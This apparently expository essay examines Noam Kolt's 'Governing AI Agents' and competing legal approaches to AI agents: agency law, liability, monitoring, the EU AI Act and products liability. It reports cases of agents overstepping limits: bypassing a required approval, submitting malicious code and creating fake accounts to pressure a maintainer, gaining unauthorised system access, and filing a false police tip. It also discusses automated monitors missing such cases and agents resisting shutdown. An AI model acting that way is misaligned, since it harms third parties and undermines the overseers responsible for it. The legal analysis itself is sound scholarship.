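# Noam Kolt's "Governing AI Agents" and rival legal framings of AI agency

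## What Kolt's article argues and the problems it finds in AI agents

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2026) examines what goes wrong when people delegate work to AI agents, by which he means AI systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, draws on the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency, the judge-made law on relationships in which one person acts for another.

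Kolt's central example is an instruction that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed in 2023 as a test of machine ability. A user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn the money into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt uses the instruction to ask whether the AI agent may use any platform, whether it must report back, whether it may hire help, and who is liable if someone suffers harm. He takes the example no further. Suppose the AI agent then posts false claims that a rival's goods are unsafe. The user never asked for the claims, and they cost the rival $400,000 in sales.

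Kolt first posted the article on SSRN, a repository for working papers, in April 2024. The version often cited as Kolt (2025) appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 14 January 2025, and the final text, in volume 101 of the *Notre Dame Law Review*, has a 2026 copyright line. Kolt kept revising the article after the arXiv posting. The final text opens with an event from nine days later, OpenAI's release of Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser.

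### The legal terms and Kolt's two tools

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A lawyer, for example, is a client's agent. This definition comes from § 1.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Restatements influence courts but do not bind them. A system can be an "AI agent" in Kolt's sense without being anyone's agent in law.

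Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a loss that was not too remote. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone acting on one's behalf, even without fault of one's own. Usually, it makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. Mens rea is the state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, that some legal wrongs require.

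The rival that lost $400,000 in sales could sue the user for negligence, alleging that the user was careless in letting the AI agent publish unchecked. If a human employee had posted the claims, the rival could try to hold the employer vicariously liable, and might have to prove that the employee knew the claims were false or did not care. With an AI agent, it is doubtful that vicarious liability would apply or that the rival could prove such a state of mind.

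Kolt uses economics to explain the structure of the agency problem and the common law for principles to handle it. In the economic account, an agent has different aims from the principal or better information, and the principal cannot tighten control very far without losing the benefits of delegating. The resulting agency costs are what the principal spends on monitoring and safeguards, plus the losses that remain. The two fields do not cover all the same relationships. Economists, for instance, treat a company's directors as agents of its shareholders, but the Restatement expressly does not. Kolt presents his article as the first to combine the two fields for AI. The closest earlier work, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield in 2019, drew on the economics of incomplete contracts but not on legal doctrine.

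Kolt applies both tools to the alignment problem, the challenge of building AI agents that pursue their goals reliably and safely. He draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that designers often omit something they care about from an objective, and that the system then pushes the missing thing to an extreme. An AI agent running an online business may make a profit through shady practices, since profit is easy to measure and the avoidance of shady practices is hard to measure. The false safety claims fit this pattern closely, because the user's instruction included a dollar figure but nothing about honesty toward competitors.

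### Four problems of delegation

The first of Kolt's four problems is information asymmetry. Before choosing an agent, a principal knows less than the agent does about its failings, as an employer does when hiring a job candidate. Afterwards, the principal may still find it hard to tell whether the agent did the work well. A user cannot easily find out beforehand whether a general AI assistant is fit for a specialised business task, and may later see rising revenue but not the listings that produced it. The common law addresses this problem in human agents by imposing a duty to disclose. Under § 8.11 of the Restatement, an agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that it knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. For example, a human shop manager who had smeared a competitor would have to tell the owner.

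Applying that rule to an AI agent requires saying what the agent "knows", which Kolt regards as an open scientific question. Researchers do not yet have a dependable way to establish what information a language model holds or whether it reports that information accurately. Kolt also does not accept the older view that a program cannot be dishonest because it merely does what its programmers wrote, since current systems can deceive people and withhold information strategically. IMDA cautions that a system's written reasoning is itself a statistical output and may not record how the system reached its decision, so reading it may not show what the system knows.

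Courts have faced a simpler version of this puzzle. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which IMDA discusses, trading software in Singapore sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure, and the losing side argued that the other party must have known of the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, and found no such knowledge. This approach worked because the software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same result. An AI agent, however, may take steps that neither its programmer nor its user contemplated. In the retail case, nobody at the developer was thinking of the rival's goods, so a court looking for the programmer's knowledge would find none, and the firms behind the system could plead its unpredictability as a defence. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, would have the law ascribe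 intentions to such systems so that courts need not look for the programmer's knowledge.

Disclosure would help the user only after the AI agent had chosen a course of action, and that choice raises the problem of authority. A legal agent's authority covers the acts that the agent may reasonably believe the principal wants done. Section 2.02 extends it to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, and under the official commentary the agent is to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done." Instructions are nearly always incomplete, sometimes deliberately because the principal is paying for someone else's judgment. The instruction to make $1 million, for example, does not specify a platform, type of customer or marketing method.

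A reasonable reader would easily infer that the user wants to advertise and does not want a lawsuit, and Kolt thinks that simple rules, such as one against illegal conduct, can help. Comparing the two products using published safety tests would surely fall within the agent's authority. It is harder to say whether repeating a customer's unverified complaint about the rival would, and a target of tenfold growth in a few months favors the riskier reading. A human agent can draw on a lifetime's experience of what people usually want when making such choices. Section 2.02 sets a standard for judging the agent's interpretation of the instruction but does not explain how to reach a good one.

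Kolt sees promise in training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. Legal agents, too, must sometimes seek clarification. But asking takes up the user's time, and too much of it defeats the purpose of delegating. AutoGPT, an early AI agent that Kolt describes, needed the user's consent for certain actions, and its developers planned to relax that requirement as the project matured. A requirement to ask also does not always hold. A member of IMDA's working group described an AI agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The AI agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix without authority, though the fix may have been just what the company wanted.

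Kolt's third problem concerns the duty of loyalty, which the common law relies on where instructions leave gaps. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The following sections forbid specific betrayals: taking a material benefit from the principal's transactions (§ 8.02), acting for the other side (§ 8.03), competing with the principal (§ 8.04), and using the principal's property or confidential information for other ends (§ 8.05). These rules all assume a self-interested human agent. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. He worries more that they will serve someone else's interests instead of the user's. Private companies build the most capable AI agents for profit, and an agent might use a customer's confidential data to train new models or write personalised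 marketing. In the retail case, it might spend part of the $100,000 on advertising from a business partner of its developer. The user would have no reason to suspect a conflict of interest, which is why fiduciary law tries to expose conflicts before anyone exploits them.

Several writers have tried to state such duties for machines. An AI agent might have to tell the user about facts that could create a conflict, and keep the user's information confidential. Kolt adds that an AI agent could be presumed disloyal unless it explains how its actions served the user. He also says that translating loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. A human agent's duty of loyalty spares the principal from writing out every qualification and prohibition in advance, which the commentary to § 8.01 gives as a merit of the rule. The duty can be stated briefly because human agents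 already understand roughly what it means to serve someone's interests. Designers of AI agents cannot list every contingency either, so they would have to build that understanding into the system.

The retail case shows another limit of loyalty, which is that it doesn't protect people other than the user. The AI agent that smeared the rival was in one sense quite loyal, because it pursued the user's target and took nothing for itself. It did the user a disservice by risking a lawsuit, but a lie that was sure to go undetected would carry no such risk and would still harm the rival. Kolt accepts that loyalty to users is too narrow, and his proposals include loyalty to wider social interests.

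The fourth problem, delegation, compounds the other three. Legal agents often appoint subagents, and AI agents can do the same. AutoGPT, for example, could create further AI agents to help with a task. AI agents can also enlist people, as when researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-4 had the model recruit a human crowd worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The common law generally bars agents from delegating their tasks. Under § 3.15 and its commentary, however, an agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

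If the retail AI agent creates a second one to write product listings, and the second invents the safety claims, it is unclear whether the user consented to the appointment by setting so large a task. It is also unclear whether the second AI agent must report only to the first or to the user as well. Kolt asks questions of this kind and observes that the test of reasonable belief again raises the problem of what an AI agent can believe. The last part of the rule works even less well for AI agents. It protects the principal by making the agent who appoints a subagent answerable for it, but an AI agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so it gives the user no such protection. Kolt thinks agency law and theory can clarify these arrangements but are unlikely to fully resolve the problems they raise. He goes on to argue that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may also fail with AI agents.

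### Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

None of these rules binds an AI agent, and Kolt does not claim that they do. He uses the common law of agency as an "analytic lens" and does not examine how it would apply directly. The four problems therefore describe failures in terms borrowed from agency law. Saying that the retail AI agent breached § 8.11, for example, does not give the user a claim against the AI agent or settle who owes the rival $400,000.

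Kolt has good reason to be cautious. Section 1.04 of the Restatement limits principals and agents to persons, meaning individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Comment e adds that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them," which makes them tools rather than agents. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but questions it in a long footnote. He notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology changes, and that the Restatement's drafters cited only one supporting article, from 2000, and passed over earlier scholarship on the other side.

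That other side includes John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Samir Chopra and Laurence White defended a similar position in a 2011 book. Matthew Scherer pointed out that agency law already deals with agents who have discretion and sometimes defy instructions. Anthony Bellia and Shawn Bayern disagreed. Bellia thought that a relationship between a person and a bot with authority would be unrecognisable as agency, and Bayern thought that agency law needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected acts by algorithms. Simon Chesterman's objection is the most damaging in practice. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so the doctrine stops applying where an AI system's conduct is most surprising. If the false safety claims fell outside the AI agent's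 authority, the user could disown them and the rival would have no one to sue. The objection is weaker where the agent is an employee, because vicarious liability, which requires an employee, can make an employer liable for wrongs committed in the course of the job even against orders.

Two official bodies considered the question of legal status in 2026, and both reached the same conclusion as the Restatement. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), AI has no legal personality in English law and can neither owe duties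 nor incur liability. Nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the Taskforce's expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can still be liable when a human employee does wrong while using AI. The statement is not binding, but Solicitors Journal, comparing it with the Singapore paper, found no court decision directly on point that might contradict it.

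The Singapore paper came out in May, after more than twenty lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry had met over three months. IMDA reports that they agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. They briefly considered whether agency rules could make a deployer (the business that puts the system to use) responsible for what it had authorised, then gave priority to contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Where an AI agent follows its instructions, they thought, existing law can "look through" it to the person who gave them. The difficulty comes when it departs from its instructions or carries them out in an unexpected way. The retail case is hard to classify because the AI agent was doing what the user had told it to do, but by a means the user had never mentioned. Section 2.02 offers a developed way of thinking about such cases, and a court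 could use it to ask what the user's instruction reasonably covered even if it refused to treat the AI agent as an agent in law. This gives some support to Kolt's choice to analyse AI agents through agency law.

Eliza Mik reviewed the article in November 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. She admired the attempt but doubted the vocabulary, asking whether one can speak of loyalty and conflicts of interest in software, or only of badly defined objectives, sloppy prompts and poor programming. She objected more sharply to Kolt's claim that AI agents are actors and no longer mere tools. If that change is supposed to bring a different legal regime into play, she argued, Kolt needs to explain when a tool becomes an actor, and he does not. He also does not say whether autonomy is absolute or a matter of degree.

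A possible reply appears in Kolt's footnote on § 1.04, where he takes up a suggestion from Chopra and White that one might treat agency as a spectrum, so that the case for applying agency doctrine to an AI agent grows stronger as the agent becomes more autonomous. IMDA's working group likewise defined autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how far a system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome. On this view, an AI agent whose user approves every listing is close to a tool, and one that runs the shop alone for three months is much further along the spectrum. This answers the second of Mik's questions better than the first, because a court has to decide whether a duty applies and a spectrum does not set a threshold. Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes in the same footnote, draws the opposite conclusion about autonomy, objecting that agency law becomes less useful as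 systems become more autonomous. The lack of a threshold matters little to a writer who wants only a lens, but it is a serious gap for anyone who would attach legal consequences to being an actor.

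## Why the usual controls on agents fall short, and what Kolt proposes

A principal can control a human agent through incentives set before the work begins, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. Kolt argues that none of these carries over easily to AI agents, because lawyers and economists developed them for humans. He instead proposes building and regulating AI agents around the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

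### Incentives

Incentives tie the agent's self-interest to the principal's. A share of the profits rewards good work, and the threat of a fine or a lawsuit deters bad work.

Suppose a false listing about the rival's goods would add $50,000 to the user's profit but carries a 20% risk of a $400,000 judgment. The expected cost of the judgment is $80,000, so the listing loses the user $30,000 on average. A human manager who bears 10% of all gains and losses would expect to lose $3,000, and would not post the listing if money were the only consideration. If the user scores an AI agent on sales, the listing raises its score and the possible judgment does not lower it. Offering the AI agent a 10% share would not help, because it has no use for money. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize."

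The philosopher Matthew Oliver objects to programming an AI agent to care about its own money, because this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Such an agent might refrain from the false listing to protect its money, but it might also take secret commissions from suppliers. Kolt shares this worry and extends it to freedom. If an AI agent valued its freedom enough for the threat of confinement to deter it, it would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

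A simpler change, which Oliver's objection does not rule out, is to subtract the user's expected legal costs from the AI agent's score. The false listing would then score minus $30,000, and the AI agent would need no interests of its own. But somebody would have to estimate the risk and cost of each kind of wrong in advance. If the risk of a judgment were 10%, the expected cost would fall to $40,000 and the listing would score plus $10,000. The AI agent would then expose the rival to a $400,000 loss only because the rival seemed unlikely to win a lawsuit.

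Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents frequently do harm because of their motives, as when a chief executive enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. But AI agents, he says, often do harm because they lack the skill for a task, particularly one unlike anything in their training data, and incentives don't give them that skill.

Project Vend fits this account, since its failures don't look like self-dealing. In this 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for profit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* that Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts on request and lost money over the month. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic repeated the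 experiment with better models and oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

An incident from July 2026 is harder to explain as incompetence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model, which had internet access and lacked the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general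 releases, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. One incident under permissive test conditions does not refute Kolt, who says only that AI agents "often" fail from incompetence. But his contrast between competence and motivation does not easily account for a system that pursues an assigned task by means it can itself identify as harmful. In the retail case, a more capable model might have avoided the error if the AI agent misread a laboratory report about the rival's goods, but if the agent invented the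 claims to sell more goods, a more capable model might invent more convincing ones.

### Monitoring

Monitoring is never complete, even with human agents, because it costs money and the principal often lacks the expertise they hired the agent for. Kolt expects AI agents to make this worse. They can work faster and on a larger scale than any human supervisor, and some of their work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is hard to judge even when the user can see all of it. The user might read a listing about the rival's goods and not know whether it is true. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a tautology in relying on humans to check systems designed to improve on human performance.

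AI systems could do some of the monitoring, which Kolt finds promising but potentially perilous because they may have the same faults as the systems they monitor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-driven search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case came to light only when staff were assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, which turned up no further cases of similar severity. People could not have read that many transcripts, but the first search shows that an automated monitor can leave a gap that nobody notices.

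A false police tip exposed a different weakness, a gap in the agent's instructions. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages for an Anthropic test. It filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved homicide, stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

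Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found that their system had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic took this long even though it built the model and had a complete record of what it did. The user of a retail AI agent would have fewer resources for searching its logs, and a 72-day delay would take up most of the "few months" in the original instruction.

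Kolt observes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. Some automated monitors now prevent problems as well as identify them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a human. A similar filter could hold back every listing that mentioned a competitor's safety record until the user approved it. But its designers would first have to think of that risk, just as Anthropic would have had to think of police forms.

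### Enforcement

A principal can dismiss a human agent, and the agent may also face legal penalties or a damaged reputation. Kolt finds difficulties with each of these for AI agents. Switching one off may be costly if a business depends on it, and some systems may resist being shut down. There may also be no convenient way to do it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent AI agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four had no documented stop option despite running autonomously, and some business platforms let customers stop all their AI agents at once but not individual ones. On such a platform, the user in the retail case might have to close the whole shop to stop one AI agent from writing listings.

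Fines, prison and disgrace deter people who value money, liberty and esteem. AI agents do not value these by default, but the companies behind them do. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whom Kolt cites, argue that AI producers may be highly sensitive to reputation and could train their systems to take it into account. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl go further in an article that The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises, arguing that the technical infrastructure around AI agents already constrains them, arguably more strongly than law disciplines human agents. For example, a user can deny software access to the page where it would publish a listing. This is a good reply to Kolt's doubts about punishing machines, but it works only where someone is able to impose the constraint and has a reason to.

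### Whose interests, and who can see

Under Kolt's principle of inclusivity, an AI agent should serve more than its user's interests, since an agent that served its user perfectly could still discriminate unfairly on price or help a criminal. Agency law already deals with some divided interests, as when several "coprincipals" appoint the same agent or trustees have to treat different beneficiaries impartially. One of the law's methods for resolving conflicts is to obtain every principal's consent, but this would be impractical for a system with millions of users. Kolt does not say how to rank the claims of users, developers and the public, or what a company should do when its AI agents negotiate for both the buyer and the seller.

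The rival in the retail case is not a coprincipal, because it never appointed the AI agent. The agent also could not give the rival's interests equal weight and still compete with it for customers. Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors propose a narrower rule, that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions even when those would advance their principals' goals. Applied to retail, this rule would let the agent undercut the rival's prices but not publish unlawful false advertising. It would not stop a developer from quietly but lawfully steering purchases toward its business partners. Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep hidden influence over AI agents that agency law does not recognise, and she would reshape the duty of loyalty to account for it.

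Visibility, Kolt's second principle, requires tools that let outsiders see what AI agents do. Kolt discusses identifiers that reveal an AI agent's involvement, real-time surveillance, activity logs, and access for auditors to a model's code and training data. With an identifier, the rival would know that an AI agent had posted the listing. The log might show whether the claims came from a customer's complaint or had no basis, and an auditor could have tested beforehand whether the system invented claims when told to increase sales. Monitoring AI agents is in some respects easier than monitoring people, because software can record its activities automatically and researchers can run experiments on it that they could not run on human agents.

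Few companies offered this kind of visibility at the end of 2025, the cutoff for an index of 30 AI agents by Staufer and colleagues, including Kolt as a senior author. For 21 of the agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Seven had stable, published technical details that websites could use to verify them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. For 12, customers had no usage monitoring or were notified only when they reached a usage limit. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so some companies may have had practices they never described.

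The first edition of the index covered 67 AI agents. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) states that fewer than 20% of their developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. The second edition covered 30 agents and recorded a reference to a safety framework for half of them. This is weak evidence of progress, because the second edition focused on widely used products and dropped many academic projects.

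Two US states now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit starting on 1 January 2027. These laws improve visibility mainly in extreme cases. California's definition covers events such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, which would exclude both the police tip and the false listings. California's deadline also starts only when the incident is discovered, so it would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip. The AI AGENT Act, a federal bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, is closer to Kolt's proposal. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require consumer AI agents to keep records of their actions and to operate under limited authorisation that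 the user can revoke.

### Who should pay

Liability, the third principle, is meant to compensate victims and to make companies and users more careful. Kolt asks who should be liable, in what circumstances and by what standard of care. Agency law gives an awkward answer to the first question, because whether a principal is liable for an agent's wrong depends on how much control the principal has. As Oliver points out, the principal's liability therefore shrinks as the agent's autonomy grows. Operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate." A user who approved every listing would be more exposed to liability than one who let the AI agent run the shop unattended. Chesterman finds agency law less useful as autonomy grows because it presumes some underlying responsibility on the part of the AI system itself.

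Kolt proposes a more practical test based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Courts or regulators could consider who had the results of safety tests, who could alter the system and who had the money and expertise to act. Companies would have much less to gain by choosing not to supervise their AI agents, because they would still have had the power to do so. Similarly, section 7.05 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Ayres and Balkin share Kolt's concern and insist that replacing a human agent with an AI agent must not lower anyone's duty of care.

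In the retail case, the developer could have tested whether the AI agent made false claims under pressure to sell, and could have changed the model for every customer at once. The deployer could have required approval for any listing that named a competitor. The user chose the ambitious target and could have checked the listings, but may have spent the $100,000 on stock and be unable to pay $400,000. On these facts, the test favours placing most of the liability on the developer and the deployer. If the deployer had provided an approval step and the user had turned it off, the two parts of the test would conflict, since the user could have prevented the harm most easily but still could not pay for it. Kolt does not explain how to weigh the two parts. If a court looked only at resources, a rich developer would have to pay for the harm caused by every careless user, but if it looked only at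 prevention, the rival might be unable to collect its damages.

Agency law is more useful to Kolt on when liability should arise. Under § 7.04, a principal is liable for wrongs within the agent's actual authority and for wrongs that the principal later ratifies. By analogy, a user who discovered the false claims and kept them online because sales were rising would have a weak defence. Section 7.05 also makes principals liable for carelessly selecting or supervising their agents, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. But the Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably.

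The foreseeability requirement matters less when a court describes the harm broadly. The developer could not have foreseen these particular claims about this rival, but it could easily have foreseen that an AI agent rewarded for sales might publish false advertising. Dropping the requirement would help victims more than it would improve conduct, because efficient deterrence depends on being able to predict the behaviour in question, as Lemley and Casey point out in a passage that Kolt cites.

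Kolt draws on § 8.08 for the standard of care. It requires an agent to act with the care and competence normal among agents in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills. By analogy, an AI agent built for retail would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. One drawback Kolt sees is that wealthy developers might avoid the higher standard by selling only general-purpose systems, leaving specialised ones to smaller companies that would make them less safe.

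### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is mostly designed to control risks before harm occurs. Gardhouse and colleagues find it poorly suited to AI agents, which became widespread only after lawmakers had drafted it. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company involved has a distinct role. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for education or the administration of justice. Running an online shop is not listed as high-risk, so most of these duties would probably not apply to the retail AI agent. The duties will not take effect until December 2027 or August 2028. Makers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, with additional ones for models that pose systemic risk.

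Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) a poor fit for systems that carry out long tasks. They find little in the Act on malicious misuse, although a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive precautions. They also find gaps in its treatment of privacy, fairness and access to the benefits of AI agents. Its provisions on human oversight face the same difficulty that Kolt describes with monitoring, because AI agents are meant to work largely without humans.

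Enforcement is also difficult. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share responsibility, which could delay action, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. Industry also helps write the standards it must meet. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that requiring companies to disclose information to each other does not fix fragmented responsibility, and that intermittent checks do not equip regulators to intervene in what AI agents are doing. In the retail case, the model's maker, the deployer and the user might each hold only part of the evidence, and a regulator making occasional checks could easily arrive after the rival had lost its sales.

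## Treating an AI agent as a product that can be defective

The EU AI Act mostly aims to prevent harm, and agency law gives an injured outsider no claim against the software itself. Products liability gives some injured people a claim against the companies that made or sold the product that hurt them. If an AI agent is a product, as a car is, a court need not decide whether the agent can know a fact or owe anyone loyalty. The claimant must prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

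### Kinds of defect and the tests for them

US law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a hairline crack that makes one soft-drink bottle explode. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every copy has it. A failure to warn leaves buyers unaware of a risk they would not notice themselves. Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, however careful they were. For design defects and failures to warn, most courts apply a test closer to whether the maker acted reasonably.

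Design and manufacturing are hard to distinguish in software. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, who teaches law and AI at KU Leuven, considers an AI system trained on bad data. If the "product" includes the training process, the data is part of the design. If the product is only the finished system, the data resembles a faulty component added during production, and the developer could be strictly liable for it. Herbosch finds the argument for the second reading compelling, though no settled case law supports it.

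Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. This test is hard to apply to AI agents, because people have little experience of them and know that they sometimes make mistakes. The risk-utility test weighs the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent. The version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that few courts have adopted that version, but most use some form of risk-utility test.

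Suppose a retail AI agent runs 1,000,000 times a year and publishes listings without asking anyone, and 300 of those runs each cause $5,000 in harm. Requiring users to confirm safety details before publication would cost $0.60 per run, or $600,000 a year. It would also cut the number of harmful runs to 100, saving $1,000,000 a year. Leaving out the confirmation step therefore points to a design defect.

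The answer depends heavily on how people use the step, which must prevent at least 120 harms to pay for itself. Herbosch warns of "alert fatigue", in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention. If users clicked through without reading and the step prevented only 100 harms, it would save $500,000, less than its cost. Under the Restatement, the claimant must show both that the alternative was worthwhile and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

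Developers can sometimes avoid liability by warning of a risk instead of removing it. Herbosch notes that the warning must go to the people who use or oversee the AI agent, but need not reach the person the agent harms. In the retail case, a notice that listings may contain errors would inform the user but would not help the rival.

### Sharkey's case for products liability

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that products liability has always grown in response to new technology. In the 19th century, a person injured by a product could generally sue only the business that had sold it to them. That changed with the car, when Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled in *MacPherson v. Buick* that an injured driver could sue the manufacturer for negligence, even though the driver had bought the car from a dealer. Mass production then brought goods to market that were made in ways the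 public could not inspect, and in 1965 the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* adopted strict liability for defective products in section 402A. This history shows that judges can adapt the doctrine to AI, but not why they should.

One of Sharkey's reasons is that lawsuits force companies to reveal information. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews trial data before a drug goes on sale, but some risks appear only when many more people take it. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep testing and to disclose what it finds, and the regulator can then tighten its requirements. Sharkey wants the same combination for AI, with strict review before release and lawsuits afterwards. Until such review exists, she sees lawsuits as a way to make companies take care and to gather the evidence regulators will need. Such evidence is scarce, as the index by Staufer and colleagues showed.

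Sharkey also answers the objection that AI systems change too much after sale to count as products. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a manufacturer had supplied turbines without asbestos, and others later added asbestos parts that injured workers. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could still have a duty to warn. Sharkey infers that an AI developer cannot test a model before release and then ignore the risks that emerge in use. A developer whose model goes into another company's product might be liable for a defective component. It might also be liable for a danger that someone else added, if the developer had reason to expect the addition.

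*DeVries* is narrower than this use of it suggests. The Court applied maritime law and limited the duty to products that require the added part. The maker must also have reason to know of the danger and no reason to think users will realise it. The analogy works well for a model that cannot run a shop until a deployer connects it to payment and publishing tools, but less well if the deployer chooses to remove an approval step that the developer built in.

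Whether AI is a product is also in question. Courts have traditionally looked for a tangible object, with odd results. They have treated aeronautical charts as products, but in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* a federal appeals court rejected a products liability claim by people who fell ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the guide was "pure thought and expression." Sharkey would have courts ask whether the reasons for products liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. Under this test, a general chatbot sold to millions would be a product, but an AI agent fine-tuned on one law firm's documents might be closer to a service.

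If the distinction still causes trouble, she would place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most easily. Kolt's test is similar but also considers who can pay. She cites *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a driver for the ride-hailing company hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian blamed the Lyft app for making the driver look away from the road, and a Florida court treated the app as a product partly because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

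### Geistfeld and the "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, also of New York University, leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In July 2026 he argued that the current definition of a malfunction could penalise developers for adding safety measures.

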